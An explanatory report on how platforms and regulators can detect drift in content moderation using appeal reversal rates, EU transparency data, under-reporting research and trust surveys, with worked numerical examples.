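In the example, the odds of an error are 9 to 91, or about 0.1, and wronged users are four times as likely to appeal. The odds that an appeal succeeds are therefore about 0.4, a probability of about 28%. A reversal rate by itself is weak evidence of the error rate. The table shows this by applying the rule in reverse, giving the error rate that would produce a 30% reversal rate under different assumptions.

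| How much likelier wronged users are to appeal | Error rate among all actions |
|---|---|
| Equally likely | 30% |
| 2 times | 18% |
| 4 times | 10% |
| 10 times | 4% |

According to Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025), Facebook removed 23.8 million posts and other items of ordinary user content in the EU in the first half of 2025, received 2.25 million appeals and restored 786,034 items. So 35% of appeals succeeded, but Facebook restored only 3.3% of what it had removed. If 10% of the removals were wrong, about the worldwide rate that Meta reported later that year, users successfully appealed a third of the wrong removals, and appealed about 7% of the correct ones and lost. They would then have been nearly five times as likely to appeal a wrong removal as a correct one. This estimate is rough because it assumes that EU removals were as accurate as those elsewhere and that Meta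 judged the appeals correctly, and because some of the appeals concerned earlier removals.

The Appeals Centre's 59% disagreement rate is higher partly because it covers different decisions. About three quarters of the cases it reviewed concerned content that a platform had left up after someone reported it, and precision doesn't cover such content. The centre disagreed with the platform in 63% of these cases, compared with 52% of removals and 35% of the few account suspensions it could review.

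People and organisations also choose which cases to dispute. Three civil society organisations that monitor hate speech supplied more than 1,000 of the reviewed cases, over a third of the total, and the centre agreed with them 68% of the time. An organisation that collects clear violations to document a pattern will often win, even against a platform that handles most reports well.

An appeals body and a platform can also judge posts by different standards. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* for November 2024 to August 2025 describes a Facebook post claiming that people who don't identify as strictly male or female should consult a psychiatrist. Meta had found no violation, but the centre recommended removing the post based on the stated aims of Meta's hateful conduct policy and the company's general principles. Meta's own labellers might well have counted the original decision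 as correct.

### What separate categories reveal

Facebook's EU figures for the first half of 2025 look very different from one rule to another.

| Rule | Removals | Share appealed | Share of appeals that succeeded | Share of removals restored after appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 10,943,611 | 4% | 27% | 1.0% |
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 2,884,181 | 14% | 55% | 7.6% |
| Restricted goods and services | 1,612,707 | 13% | 39% | 5.2% |
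| Cybersecurity | 1,577,212 | 3% | 94% | 2.5% |
| Hateful conduct | 923,388 | 21% | 12% | 2.5% |
| Fraud and deception | 592,544 | 24% | 54% | 12.8% |
| All removals | 23,800,120 | 9% | 35% | 3.3% |

Facebook restored 2.5% of its removals under each of its cybersecurity and hateful conduct rules, but 94% of the cybersecurity appeals succeeded, compared with 12% of the hateful conduct appeals. This is probably because few people contest a cybersecurity removal unless they have a good case, while one in five people accused of hateful conduct objects. Reviewers may also be too quick to confirm hateful conduct removals. The eightfold difference in appeal success therefore doesn't show that cybersecurity enforcement is eight times worse.

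Comparing a rule with its own past is a safer way to detect drift than comparing it with other rules. The last column is still useful for deciding where to look first. If most restored items had been removed by mistake, at least one in ten fraud removals was wrong, not counting wrongful removals that users never appealed.

The Appeals Centre's data add the direction of the error. This table shows how often it disagreed with platforms in each policy area.

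| Policy area | Content removed | Content left up |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted goods and services | 65 of 100 (65%) | 0 of 19 (0%) |
| Hate speech | 35 of 77 (45%) | 1,006 of 1,433 (70%) |
| Violence and crime | 12 of 20 (60%) | 138 of 183 (75%) |
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 111 of 229 (48%) | 11 of 18 (61%) |
| Harassment and bullying | 17 of 40 (43%) | 29 of 79 (37%) |

Pooling both columns gives an overturn rate of 55% for restricted goods and 69% for hate speech, but the errors call for opposite corrections. In the hate speech cases, platforms mostly removed too little. In the restricted goods cases, they removed too much, and the centre never found that they had left up something they should have removed, though 19 cases is a small sample. In one restricted goods dispute, Facebook had suspended a group in Cyprus, and the centre found that an exception for discussing the medical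 merits of prescription drugs should have protected it.

The pooled rate for hate speech was 50% in the centre's first report and later rose to 69%. A change in the mix of cases can explain much of this rise, which might otherwise be read as drift. Some of the earlier disputes came from people who wanted their own posts back, whereas 95% of the later cases concerned posts that a platform had left up, many of them chosen by the monitoring organisations. To find out whether platforms had become worse at handling hate speech, the centre would have to compare cases of the same type from the same kinds of complainant.

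Facebook's reviewers rarely change a decision to leave something up. In the first half of 2025, people who had reported ordinary user content challenged 1.94 million such decisions in the EU, and Facebook removed the content in 10% of cases. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the Appeals Centre disagreed with Facebook in 55% of the 599 cases of this type it reviewed. Either the centre receives much stronger cases or Facebook's second reviewers repeat the errors of the first. There is some reason to suspect the latter. KPMG compared the audits required by the Digital Services Act and found that content moderation duties drew the most negative opinions, with internal complaint handling among the worst. Facebook could settle the question by giving outside experts a random sample of the complaints it rejected.

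Appeals can also provide detail that audits can't easily match. Estimating a precision of 91% to within one percentage point takes about 3,100 labelled removals. Doing that for every combination of the EU's 24 official languages and the 14 rules that Facebook lists would take more than a million. Appeals arrive sorted by language and rule, so a company can use them to decide which few combinations to audit.

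Meta publishes a breakdown by language of its "automation overturn rate", the share of automated actions that it later reverses. In the first half of 2025, the rate on Facebook ranged from about 6% for Slovenian and Romanian to 23% for Italian and 25% for Maltese. The combined rate for Facebook and Instagram was 4.1%, lower than the figure for any language, so the two measures must have different denominators. The language figures cover ordinary user content on Facebook, while the combined figure covers both platforms and may include accounts, which Facebook closes automatically in very large numbers. Meta calls the rate only a rough guide to accuracy, since some reversed actions were not errors and some errors are never reversed.

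### Disputes that nobody could judge

The Appeals Centre made 10,285 decisions in the year to March 2026. In 7,378 of them, the platform had not supplied the content, so the centre decided in the user's favour by default. Most of these disputes concerned suspended accounts. The centre asks for the last item that supposedly broke the rules, but platforms often reply that they can't find it or send something else, such as the text of the user's profile.

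If default decisions count as wins for users, platforms lost 88% of all disputes. That figure depends heavily on whether platforms cooperate, because a platform that stopped sending content would lose every dispute by default, even if its moderation hadn't changed.

Leaving out the defaults also affects the 59% figure, because those cases differ from the reviewed ones. The overturn rate would be 17% if the platform had been right in every missing case and 88% if it had been wrong in all of them. A middle estimate of about 47% assumes that the missing cases would have gone the same way as reviewed cases of the same type. It is lower than 59% because most of the missing cases were account suspensions, where the centre disagreed with platforms only 35% of the time.

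Default decisions can also create a false appearance of drift. The European Commission reports that out-of-court bodies overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok that they closed in the first half of 2025. Maynard's blog post *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* adds up the very large platforms' own reports for the second half and finds that 6,641 of 7,770 decided disputes (85.5%) went against the platform.

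Maynard suggests that stronger cases may survive to this stage, or that platforms may review their own decisions too generously. A third explanation, default decisions, probably accounts for much of the rise. The Appeals Centre began issuing them in large numbers in August 2025, when its monthly decisions rose from 110 to 818. The DSA Observatory's *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* compares five such bodies over different periods, so a combined rate can also change when one body becomes busier than the rest.

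### When removals double

In Davy's example from late 2024, Meta's removals for nudity roughly doubled and successful appeals more than doubled, while total appeals stayed level. This is unusual compared with what would have happened if Meta had removed twice as much with the same accuracy. In the comparison below, the removal figures are close to the real ones, but the appeal numbers are invented.

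| | Before | Twice the removals, same accuracy | The pattern in Davy's example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removals | 33 million | 66 million | 66 million |
| Appeals | 2 million | 4 million | 2 million |
| Successful appeals | 400,000 | 800,000 | 900,000 |
| Failed appeals | 1.6 million | 3.2 million | 1.1 million |

Successful appeals would have doubled even if accuracy had stayed the same. Davy therefore has good grounds to conclude that the number of wrongful removals rose, but the increase in successful appeals does not show that precision fell. Failed appeals should also have doubled but instead decreased, which is stranger. Many of the extra removals may have been of pornographic spam, whose posters seldom appeal. Or Meta's reviewers may have become more lenient, in which case some of the extra successful appeals resulted from that leniency rather than from a change in the original decisions.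 A random audit of that quarter's removals could have distinguished these explanations.

TikTok (2025) reported that in the first half of 2025, appeals grew where enforcement grew, while the share of appeals that succeeded stayed broadly stable. The stable share suggests that the rate of mistakes did not rise much, but a platform that removes more content at the same error rate still wrongs more people.

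Meta monitors for such changes itself. According to its 2025 report on Facebook, after launching an automated tool it tracks how many actions the tool takes, how many users appeal and how often the appeals succeed. If these figures look abnormal, engineers may investigate. For an AI classifier, they send a sample of recent decisions to human labellers, or retire the tool if it has clearly broken. For a tool that removes copies of known violations, they re-review the original item to check that it still breaks the rules. This follows the sequence recommended in statistical theory, which is to use complaints to detect a possible problem and a sample of decisions to confirm it. But Meta has not published a definition of "abnormal", and saying that engineers "may" investigate does not commit the company to doing so.

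### What published precision adds

Davy also criticised Meta for not publishing its precision, but Meta has since done so. Its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (11 December 2025) gave worldwide figures for the first time, of more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. Independent experts commissioned by Facebook had asked for such measures in 2019. They also wanted reversal rates published, but warned against using them as the only public measure of accuracy.

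Meta reported that about one in ten removals was wrong, and that fewer than one in every 1,000 pieces of content people produced was wrongly removed. The second figure sounds much better because it counts all content, almost all of which is harmless and never comes close to removal. If people produced 200 billion items in the quarter, an error rate of 0.1% would still mean 200 million wrongful removals.

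By mid-2026 Instagram's precision had risen to about 92%. A platform can raise its precision by making better decisions or by acting only on the clearest violations. The Danish publication *Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed* (roughly, "a glossy picture of transparency"), citing research by the organisation Digitalt Ansvar, reports that Meta cut the volume of moderation on Instagram in the EU by 74% in 2025, after changing its policies and approach.

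Suppose a platform used to remove 1,000 posts with 87% precision and now removes 260 with 92% precision. Wrongful removals fall from 130 to about 21, but correct removals also fall, from 870 to about 239. If the rules and the amount of rule-breaking have stayed the same, the platform now misses far more violations, which precision does not measure.

Recall, the share of violations a system catches, would reveal the loss, and the EU now requires platforms to report it for their automated moderation. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) collected the figures for the second half of 2025. Facebook reported 96% precision, 52% recall and 100% accuracy, where accuracy means the share of all items classified correctly. These figures imply that its automation missed almost half the violations but was still almost perfectly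 accurate, which is possible because violations are rare. If one post in 1,000 breaks the rules, a system that misses half of them still classifies about 99.95% of posts correctly. Accuracy is therefore of little use for detecting drift. Not every reported recall figure is credible either. YouTube's figure of 0.15% for user content probably reflects its method of calculation more than its system's performance.

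Meta's precision figure measures decisions about content, so it doesn't show how often the company wrongly suspends accounts. In the first half of 2025, Facebook closed 108.7 million accounts in the EU, most of them automatically. Their owners sent 3.8 million appeals, more than Facebook received about removed content, and Facebook restored 861,537 accounts. Outside review also works least well for account suspensions, because platforms so rarely send the Appeals Centre the content it needs. If the system for suspending accounts drifted, complaints might be the only evidence outsiders have.

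### When the measuring instrument changes

Changes in labelling moved Meta's measured prevalence in 2025, as they had in 2024. In the third quarter, it rose for nudity and violent content on Facebook and Instagram, and for bullying on Facebook. Meta attributed this largely to better training for reviewers and changes to their workflow. In the next quarter, measured prevalence of nudity on Instagram went from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.09–0.11%. Meta wrote that it "appeared to increase" because of how reviewers had labelled the samples. An apparent rise of about half would trigger almost any alert based on this measure, even if users were seeing no more nudity than before.

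A change in labelling can raise measured prevalence and make precision look better at the same time. Reviewers who learn to recognise more violations will find more of them among the posts people view, and they may also agree with more of the platform's removals. If the reviewers who label removals received the new training, it could account for part of Instagram's improvement in precision from 87% to 92%.

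In the first half of 2026, the prevalence of nudity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08%. Meta credits large language models, but this was also the first report due to reflect its use of AI to measure prevalence. Moderation and measurement may therefore have changed in the same half-year, which makes it hard to say how much of the fall was real. If similar models do both jobs, the measuring model could also miss violations that the enforcement model misses, and reported prevalence would be too low.

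A company can avoid this confusion by running both methods on the same sample for a while. Suppose the old method gives a prevalence of 0.10% in both spring and summer, while the new one gives 0.07% in summer. Nothing has improved, and the company should rescale its earlier figures before comparing them with later ones. If the old method also gives 0.07% in summer, the improvement is probably real.

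Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) says people will continue to measure performance as AI takes over more enforcement. One success it lists is an 80% fall in user reports of accounts impersonating well-known people. That is encouraging, but a system that also removed genuine parody and fan accounts would produce the same fall. Appeals from the owners of removed accounts would help show whether this was happening.

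### The first comparable reports

Since July 2025 the EU has required a common format for transparency reports. According to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*, platforms published the first reports in this format in February 2026 and those for the first half of 2026 in August. The European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under DSA bring enhanced clarity* claims that the volume of moderation decisions is now easy to compare across platforms.

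Trujillo and colleagues compared the first reports from the eight largest social media platforms with the Commission's public database, where platforms must log each moderation decision, and found problems with all eight. YouTube reported taking about 30 million actions against user content on its own initiative but logged 170,000. Snapchat reported 19.8 million and logged 690,000. Facebook's two figures were within about 7% of each other. Researchers who divided a platform's appeals by its removals could therefore get very different results depending on which source they used for the number of removals.

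Reversal rates differ widely between platforms as well. In Maynard's totals for the second half of 2025, platforms reversed their decisions in 39% of the 45.3 million internal complaints for which they disclosed an outcome. The rate was 46% at TikTok and under 10% at YouTube, while Google Search received 17.8 million complaints and disclosed no outcomes. YouTube's low rate could mean that it makes few mistakes, that it rejects too many valid complaints or that it receives an unusual number of bad ones. YouTube also suspended users 1.5 million times for repeatedly filing unfounded complaints. Tightening or relaxing that policy could change its reversal rate without any change in its moderation.

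These records are also slow to reach the public. TikTok took a median of 17.6 days to log a decision in the database, and X took 30.9. Drift that began in January 2026 would not have appeared in a half-yearly report until August. The Appeals Centre took 65 days on average to decide a case. Meta, by contrast, decided half of all complaints on Facebook and Instagram within about an hour in the first half of 2025, so it could notice a change in appeals on the day the change began. Only the company can use appeals as an early warning, and outsiders can mostly check afterwards whether it did.

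The August reports also show changes in who makes and reviews the decisions. Social Media Today reports that TikTok removed about 104 million items in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them without human review. TikTok had 3,738 human moderators for the EU, down from 6,354 in October 2024. Social Media Today also reports that the number at Meta fell from about 7,700 in March to about 5,900 in the August report. If the people or systems that review appeals change as well, the rate of successful appeals may no longer be comparable with its baseline.

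Reports of hate speech on Facebook in the EU fell by about 19% from the previous half-year, and reports of bullying fell by about 30%. Social Media Today suggests declining use of Facebook may be part of the reason. Dividing the number of reports by time spent on the platform would correct for this. If the rate still fell, Meta would need other evidence to tell whether users were seeing less abuse or had become less willing to report it.

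## Studies of who complains and who stays silent

A fall in user reports can mean that people are having fewer problems, that they have stopped reporting them, or that they have left. In his 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that people who notice a service getting worse can leave, which he called exit, or complain, which he called voice. Loyal users stay, and either complain or wait for things to improve.

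Hirschman wanted to explain why Nigeria's railways had competed so badly with trucks. As The Conference Board's *Exit, Voice, and Albert O. Hirschman* recounts, the angriest and potentially most vocal businesses had quickly switched to trucks. The government subsidised the railways, so managers didn't care much about the lost revenue, and the customers who might have pressed them to improve had left.

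A platform could lose its warnings in the same way. Suppose it has 10,000 vocal users, who complain about 40% of the mistakes that affect them, and 90,000 quiet users, who complain about 1%. At first, the system's mistakes affect 5% of users a month. That share then doubles to 10%, and 70% of the vocal users leave.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 100,000 | 93,000 |
| Users wronged each month | 5,000 | 9,300 |
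| Complaints from vocal users | 200 | 120 |
| Complaints from quiet users | 45 | 90 |
| All complaints | 245 | 210 |

The error rate has doubled, but complaints have fallen by 14%. Complaints per user have also fallen, by 8%, so adjusting for the number of users would still miss the rise in errors.

How far this happens depends partly on whether users have an alternative. Beard, Macher and Mayo, in *Market Structure, Quality and Consumer Behavior*, show that in theory competition could either increase or reduce complaints. Their data on US local telephone service gave considerable support to Hirschman's view.

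People who stay and say nothing aren't necessarily content. *Beyond Exit and Voice* (Istanbulluoglou et al.) cites studies from 1977 and 2010 estimating that half of customers with a problem never complain. *Silent Voices* examined 177 such people, who had experienced poor service from restaurants, garages or medical providers, and distinguished loyal customers from neglectful ones. At restaurants and garages, the loyal customers were more likely to intend to return. In medical services there was no difference, perhaps because changing doctors is harder. A social network that all of someone's friends use may also be hard to leave, in which case continued use is weak evidence of satisfaction.

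### Measuring silence in city complaints

People's tendency to report problems is hard to measure because nobody has a list of the ones they didn't report. City governments face the same difficulty, since they rely on residents to tell them about fallen trees and flooded streets. A neighbourhood that sends few reports may have few problems, or its residents may rarely report them.

*Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (Liu, Bhandaram and Garg, 2022) uses repeat reports to estimate how quickly residents report a problem. Once a first report establishes that a branch has fallen, the paper counts further reports by other people until an inspector arrives or a fixed period ends. The reporting rate is the number of further reports divided by the total length of these periods. If reports arrive independently and at a steady rate, the average delay before the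 first one is 1 divided by that rate.

For example, suppose two neighbourhoods each report 100 fallen branches, and inspectors take five days on average to reach them, making 500 branch-days of waiting in each place. During that wait, residents of the first neighbourhood send 100 further reports about the same branches. That is a rate of 0.2 per branch per day, which implies an average delay of five days before a branch is first reported. Residents of the second send 25, which gives a rate of 0.05 and an average delay of 20 days. If someone clears away any branch that goes unreported for ten days, the same model implies that the first neighbourhood failed to report about 14% of its branches and the second about 61%. The total number of fallen branches was therefore about 116 in the first neighbourhood and 254 in the second.

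Liu and colleagues applied the method to 223,416 requests that New Yorkers made about street trees between June 2017 and June 2020. The table shows their estimates of how long an average-sized tree problem goes unreported.

| Problem | Manhattan | Queens |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | 2.2 days | 4.3 days |
| Illegal damage to a tree | 15.9 days | 30.7 days |
| Roots affecting a sewer or pavement | 111.3 days | 221.2 days |

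Reporting speed varied more between smaller areas, and downtown Manhattan reported about three times as fast as Queens. Areas with higher incomes, more graduates and more white residents tended to report faster. Raw counts would have misled the city, because the areas with more reported incidents per tree had, if anything, slightly lower reporting rates. The team found similarly large gaps between neighbourhoods in more than 900,000 reports from Chicago.

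The estimated delays are less certain than the comparisons. The simple model did not fit the New York data, so the team added a component in which about two thirds of incidents receive no further reports. The method also depends on several people independently coming across the same problem. Because repeat calls from one person would violate that assumption, the researchers removed them using anonymised caller identities supplied by the parks department.

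Agostini, Pierson and Garg (2023), in *A Bayesian Spatial Model to Correct Under-Reporting in Urban Crowdsourcing*, use reports from neighbouring districts to infer where floods went unreported. If every district around a silent one reports flooding, the silent one has probably flooded too. Their model gives each district a hidden state, flooded or dry, and makes neighbouring districts likely to share it. It also gives each district its own probability of reporting a flood, which depends on features such as income, race and home ownership. The model estimates the hidden states and the reporting probabilities together. In their estimates for Hurricane Ida in 2021, each neighbour that is flooded rather than dry multiplies a district's odds of flooding by about 1.8.

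The researchers pooled data from three storms and estimated that the reporting rate for white New Yorkers was 24% higher than for Black residents, 18% higher than for Hispanic residents and 12% higher than for Asian residents. These estimates are hard to confirm. The team fitted the model to the first four hours or so of reports after Ida, when 177 of 2,221 districts had reported, and used it to predict which districts would report over the following week. It beat two methods that ignored under-reporting, but a version that assumed everyone was equally likely to report a flood did just as well, as might be expected, because a district whose residents don't report floods will look dry in the later reports too. The version that allowed for unequal reporting was clearly better only in simulations, where the researchers knew which districts had flooded because they had generated the data from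 that same model.

The two studies agree about race but not about renters. Liu and colleagues found faster reporting of tree problems where more people rent, while Agostini and colleagues found more reporting of floods where more people own their homes. Differences in method may explain this, or owners may have more to lose from a flood than from a damaged street tree. Either way, a company that has measured how readily people report one kind of problem shouldn't assume the result applies to another.

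A platform could use repeat reports to study harmful posts, counting views instead of days, since many people see the same post. If confirmed violations in English receive one further report for every 500 views and those in Portuguese one for every 2,000, Portuguese speakers are a quarter as likely to report. This wouldn't work for wrongful removals, because only the author can appeal, so there is no second report to count. The spatial method might work, with similar posts taking the place of neighbouring districts. If a classifier removes ten almost identical posts about a medicine and three authors appeal successfully, the other seven removals were probably wrong too. But the spatial model assumes that nobody reports a flood that didn't happen, so a platform would have to count only upheld appeals and trust its reviewers to judge them correctly.

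### Why social media users don't report

Researchers can also ask people directly. Hakami, Shafin and colleagues (2025) surveyed 230 students at a US university for *Victim-Centred Abuse Investigations and Defenses for Social Media Platforms*. Internet Matters' *Understanding & improving how kids report online harm* describes a survey of 1,000 UK children. *Children's online experiences research report* (2026), from Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, also includes a survey.

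| Survey | Who had the problem | Problem | Share who reported it to the platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hakami and colleagues | 116 students | Any abuse they had experienced | 56% |
| Internet Matters | 71% of the children | Any online harm they had experienced | 36% |
| Ofcom | 852 children aged 11 to 17 | Harmful content seen in the past four weeks | 12% |

These figures differ partly because they come from different questions. A student who suffered abuse ten times and reported it once, for example, counts as someone who reported. A company needs to know how likely users are to report each problem, so Ofcom's 12% is probably the most useful of the three figures. People also have more reason to report abuse aimed at them than an unpleasant video in their feed.

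In the student survey, 51 people had not reported their abuse. Twenty thought it wasn't serious enough, 15 were used to it, nine didn't know they could report it and seven couldn't do so anonymously. The 15 who were used to it are a particular concern for monitoring drift, because if people come to see a frequent problem as normal, they will become less likely to report it as the system gets worse. People whose abuse had affected them badly had reported it more often (58%) than those it had affected little (44%), although only 19 people were badly affected. A system that drifts into making many minor mistakes may therefore produce fewer complaints than one that makes a few serious ones.

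The most common reason children gave Ofcom for not reporting was that they didn't know how (27%), even though 87% of those aged 11 to 17 had heard of reporting tools. *Available but Not Usable* (2026), a study of teenagers using four platforms, suggests why. TikTok and Snapchat reveal the report option when someone presses and holds on the content, while Instagram and YouTube put it in a three-dot menu. One participant searched for it on TikTok, didn't think of a long press and gave up. Another found it without difficulty. Surveys of people who completed a report miss users who give up, so Ofcom's finding that 86% of children who reported harmful content found the tools easy doesn't show that they are easy for children in general.

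Many people also doubt that reporting achieves anything. According to Internet Matters' *New report reveals 7 in 10 children experience harm online*, four in ten children agreed that platforms don't respond or take too long. There are some grounds for this doubt, since only 27% of the children in Ofcom's survey who had reported content said the platform took it down. Ignoring valid reports could therefore reduce the number a platform receives.

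Others stay silent out of fear. One student told Hakami and colleagues that people think twice about reporting because they might get banned themselves for how they responded to the abuse. *I thought it was my mistake, but it's really the design* (2025) studied the reporting tools on Facebook and X with users with impaired sight. One participant had heard rumours of penalties for suspicious behaviour and was "afraid to just touch anything". Several participants suspected their reports mainly helped the platform tune its algorithms.

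Vulnerable people sometimes complain more than others. Internet Matters found that 54% of vulnerable children had reported a harm, compared with 33% of other children. In the student survey, 74% of women who had experienced abuse reported it, compared with 48% of men. The abuse had also affected the women more, which may explain some of the gap. In New York, by contrast, reports tended to come more slowly from poorer areas. A company has to measure these differences on its own service.

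### Complaints that mislead

Complaints can also rise when the system hasn't changed. One cause is coordinated mass reporting, in which a group sends many reports to try to get someone's posts removed. Suppose a platform usually receives 5,000 reports a week about 4,000 different posts, and a group sends another 5,000 about 20 other posts. Reports double, but the number of reported posts rises by only 0.5%, so charting both would show that the extra reports concern only a few posts. The charts wouldn't show whether those posts break the rules, because a harmful post can also attract thousands of reports. To determine that, reviewers should judge the posts without knowing how many people reported them.

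Campaigns also undermine statistical estimates of harm. When Dai and colleagues separate true reports from false ones, they put the minimum rate at which a system harms a group at:

(β − F) ÷ (T − F)

β is again the group's over-representation among reports. T and F are the reporting propensities of members the system harmed and members it didn't, as multiples of the whole population's average reporting rate, and T has to be larger than F. With β = 1.5, T = 2 and F = 1, the system must be harming at least half the group. If a campaign had actually raised F to 1.4, the same reports would imply only 17%. If F had reached 1.5, they would be no evidence of harm at all.

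Platforms can punish false reporting, as YouTube does when it suspends people who repeatedly make unfounded complaints. Hakami and colleagues propose charging abusive reporters for the cost of checking their claims. But honest users already worry about penalties, so such a policy could also silence some of them.

A steady number of complaints about correct decisions is harmless, but that number can jump when people dislike a rule. To check whether complaints still point to errors, a company can mix a sample of contested decisions with a random sample of all decisions and have reviewers judge them without knowing which is which. In the earlier appeals example, 17% of contested removals were wrong, compared with 2% of all removals. If the two shares were about the same, complaints would be no better than chance for finding mistakes.

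Publicity can raise complaints too. Dai and colleagues note that after the GPT-4o update in April 2025, some people posted alarming responses that they had provoked on purpose. Sorting moderation appeals by the date of the original decision, instead of the date of the appeal, can help show whether publicity caused a rise. Suppose a newspaper runs a story about wrongful removals on 1 June and appeals double. If the story caused the rise, people will also contest more of May's removals. If the system developed a fault on 1 June, the extra appeals will mostly concern removals since then. This check works only if users can still contest old decisions, and it can't rule out a fault that began before the story. A random audit of decisions from before and after the suspected change could rule that out.

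A redesigned complaint form can immediately change how many complaints a company receives. The company can measure this effect by keeping a random 5% of users on the old form. Suppose complaints per million removals rise from 1,000 to 2,000 among users with the new form. If the rate stays at 1,000 among users with the old form, the new form caused the whole increase. If it rises to 1,500, something else raised complaints by half, and the new form raised them by another third, from 1,500 to 2,000.

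### Correcting for unequal reporting

Once a company has estimated how likely different groups of users are to report problems, it can weight their complaints accordingly. If Portuguese speakers are a quarter as likely as English speakers to report a harmful post, each upheld report from a Portuguese speaker counts as four. This assumes that users are still as likely to report as when the company made its estimates, which is doubtful if they are losing faith in reporting. If Portuguese speakers became half as likely to report, their weighted total would also halve, and the company would think the problem was shrinking. Weighting also magnifies random variation in small groups, and it can't help with people who never report.

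Repeat reports would let a company keep its estimates up to date. It could also compare reports with a survey of what people have seen. In Ofcom's survey of 4,443 UK adults, *Experiences of hateful content* (2026), 78% of LGBTQ+ internet users had encountered homophobic content in the past year, compared with 47% of others. If both groups sent a platform the same number of reports per person about such content, LGBTQ+ users who saw it would be about 60% as likely to report it as other users who saw it. The true figure could be lower, because the survey measured whether people had seen any such content, not how often.

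It is safer to use these estimates to decide where to look for problems. New York's parks department is considering proactive inspections in areas that report less. A platform could audit more decisions in languages where users rarely complain. If its estimates of users' propensity to complain were wrong, it would waste some of its reviewers' time but would not miscalculate its error rate.

Prompting a random sample of users can measure silence directly. Instagram's survey of bad experiences asked people about problems, including ones they hadn't reported. A company could also send a one-tap invitation to appeal to 10,000 randomly chosen people whose content was removed, and send the usual notice to another 10,000. Suppose reviewers who don't know which group an appeal came from uphold 80 appeals from the first group and 20 from the second. At least 60 people in the second group probably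 had a good case and said nothing, which would mean that at most a quarter of wronged users appeal under the usual process. Repeating the experiment every few months would show whether that share was falling.

The experiment assumes that reviewers recognise valid appeals and that the prompt doesn't lead them to uphold weaker ones. Not everyone has to respond, but the result is a minimum because people who ignore the invitation may also have valid appeals. An ordinary survey makes the stronger assumption that people who answer have had the same experiences as people who don't. Without that assumption, if 2,000 of 10,000 authors reply and 300 of them were wronged, the true rate could be from 3% to 83%.

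A company should track departures as well as complaints because people can substitute one for the other, as an encyclopedia article on Hirschman's book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* points out. *Some Customers Would Rather Leave Without Saying Goodbye* examines services where some customers cancel and others stop responding, so a company has to track activity as well as closed accounts. To learn whether mistakes drive people away, it could use a random audit to identify wrongly removed posts, then compare how many of the people who wrote them leave with how many similar users do. This assumes that the two groups would otherwise have left at the same rate, which may not hold if people who write borderline posts were already less attached to the platform.

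Grouping users by how often they complained in the past would reveal the problem in the example at the start of this section. Monthly complaints per remaining user doubled in both groups, from 2% to 4% among vocal users and from 0.05% to 0.1% among quiet ones, even though the overall rate fell. This comparison assumes that the vocal users who stayed were as inclined to complain as those who left. If the most inclined left first, the increase would be smaller.

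Departures may also be too rare to give much warning. Among girls in Ofcom's survey who had seen harmful content, 20% told an adult but only 3% stopped using the app or site where they saw it.

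## Surveys: what trust questions measure and what they miss

A survey can reach people who neither complain nor leave. A company can ask a random sample of users each month whether they are satisfied, or whether they trust its moderation, without waiting for complaints. But the answers describe users' opinions, which can change when the system hasn't, or stay the same when it has.

### Trust, reliance, satisfaction and trustworthiness

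Organisational researchers most often use the definition of trust from *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995), which is about people at work. It defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions because one expects that party to do something important, whether or not one can monitor or control it. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on machines, defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Beliefs about a system shape this attitude, the attitude shapes what people intend to do, and those intentions lead to reliance, which is a behaviour.

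People can rely on something they don't trust. Mayer and colleagues give the example of an employee who cooperates with an untrustworthy colleague because a powerful manager would punish the colleague for any harm. A lack of alternatives can have the same effect. A patients' group may stay on Facebook because its members are there, even if its organisers expect to lose posts about medicines. Operators can also trust a machine without relying on it, for example when they don't have time to switch it on.

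Satisfaction is a judgement about an experience, such as an evening spent watching videos. Trustworthiness is a property of the system and doesn't depend on what anyone thinks of it.

| | What it is | One way to measure it | Why it might stay high during drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | An attitude or willingness | Agreement with "I can trust the system" | Users haven't noticed the errors |
| Reliance | Behaviour | How often people follow a chatbot's advice | Users have no alternative |
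| Satisfaction | A judgement about an experience | "How satisfied are you with your feed?" | The feed is pleasant but no longer serves its purpose |
| Trustworthiness | A property of the system | A random audit | The auditors apply rules that have drifted too |

Lee and See call trust well calibrated when it matches what the system can do. For detecting drift, another property they describe, resolution, matters more. Resolution is poor when a large change in a system's capability produces only a small change in trust. Users might give a chatbot 5.2 out of 7 when 95% of its answers are correct and 5.1 when 85% are, so the survey score would barely change even though the error rate had tripled. Trust can also lack functional specificity, meaning people judge the system as a whole and not its parts. Someone who likes Instagram's videos may report trusting Instagram without having any view of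 its moderation.

### A widely used scale

In 2000, Jian, Bisantz and Drury published what became the most widely used questionnaire on trust in automation. It has 12 statements, which people rate from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Seven express trust, such as "The system is dependable", and five express distrust, such as "The system is deceptive". Jian and colleagues regarded trust and distrust as opposite ends of one dimension, so many researchers reverse the five distrust scores and average all 12.

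*To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the scale works for AI. In the study, 1,485 US residents each watched two videos, one of a self-driving car and one of a chatbot. One system worked well and the other failed. The failing car seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian, and the failing chatbot claimed that the sky is brown. The scale distinguished the working systems from the failing ones, and this difference accounted for 45% of the variation in trust scores.

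However, the answers did not fit a single dimension. On a common measure of misfit, which should be below 0.06, the one-dimensional model scored 0.157. A model with separate dimensions for trust and distrust scored 0.103, still above the limit, though it passed two other tests of fit. People who trusted a system more tended to distrust it less, but the correlation was −0.70, so a person could still score high on both or low on both.

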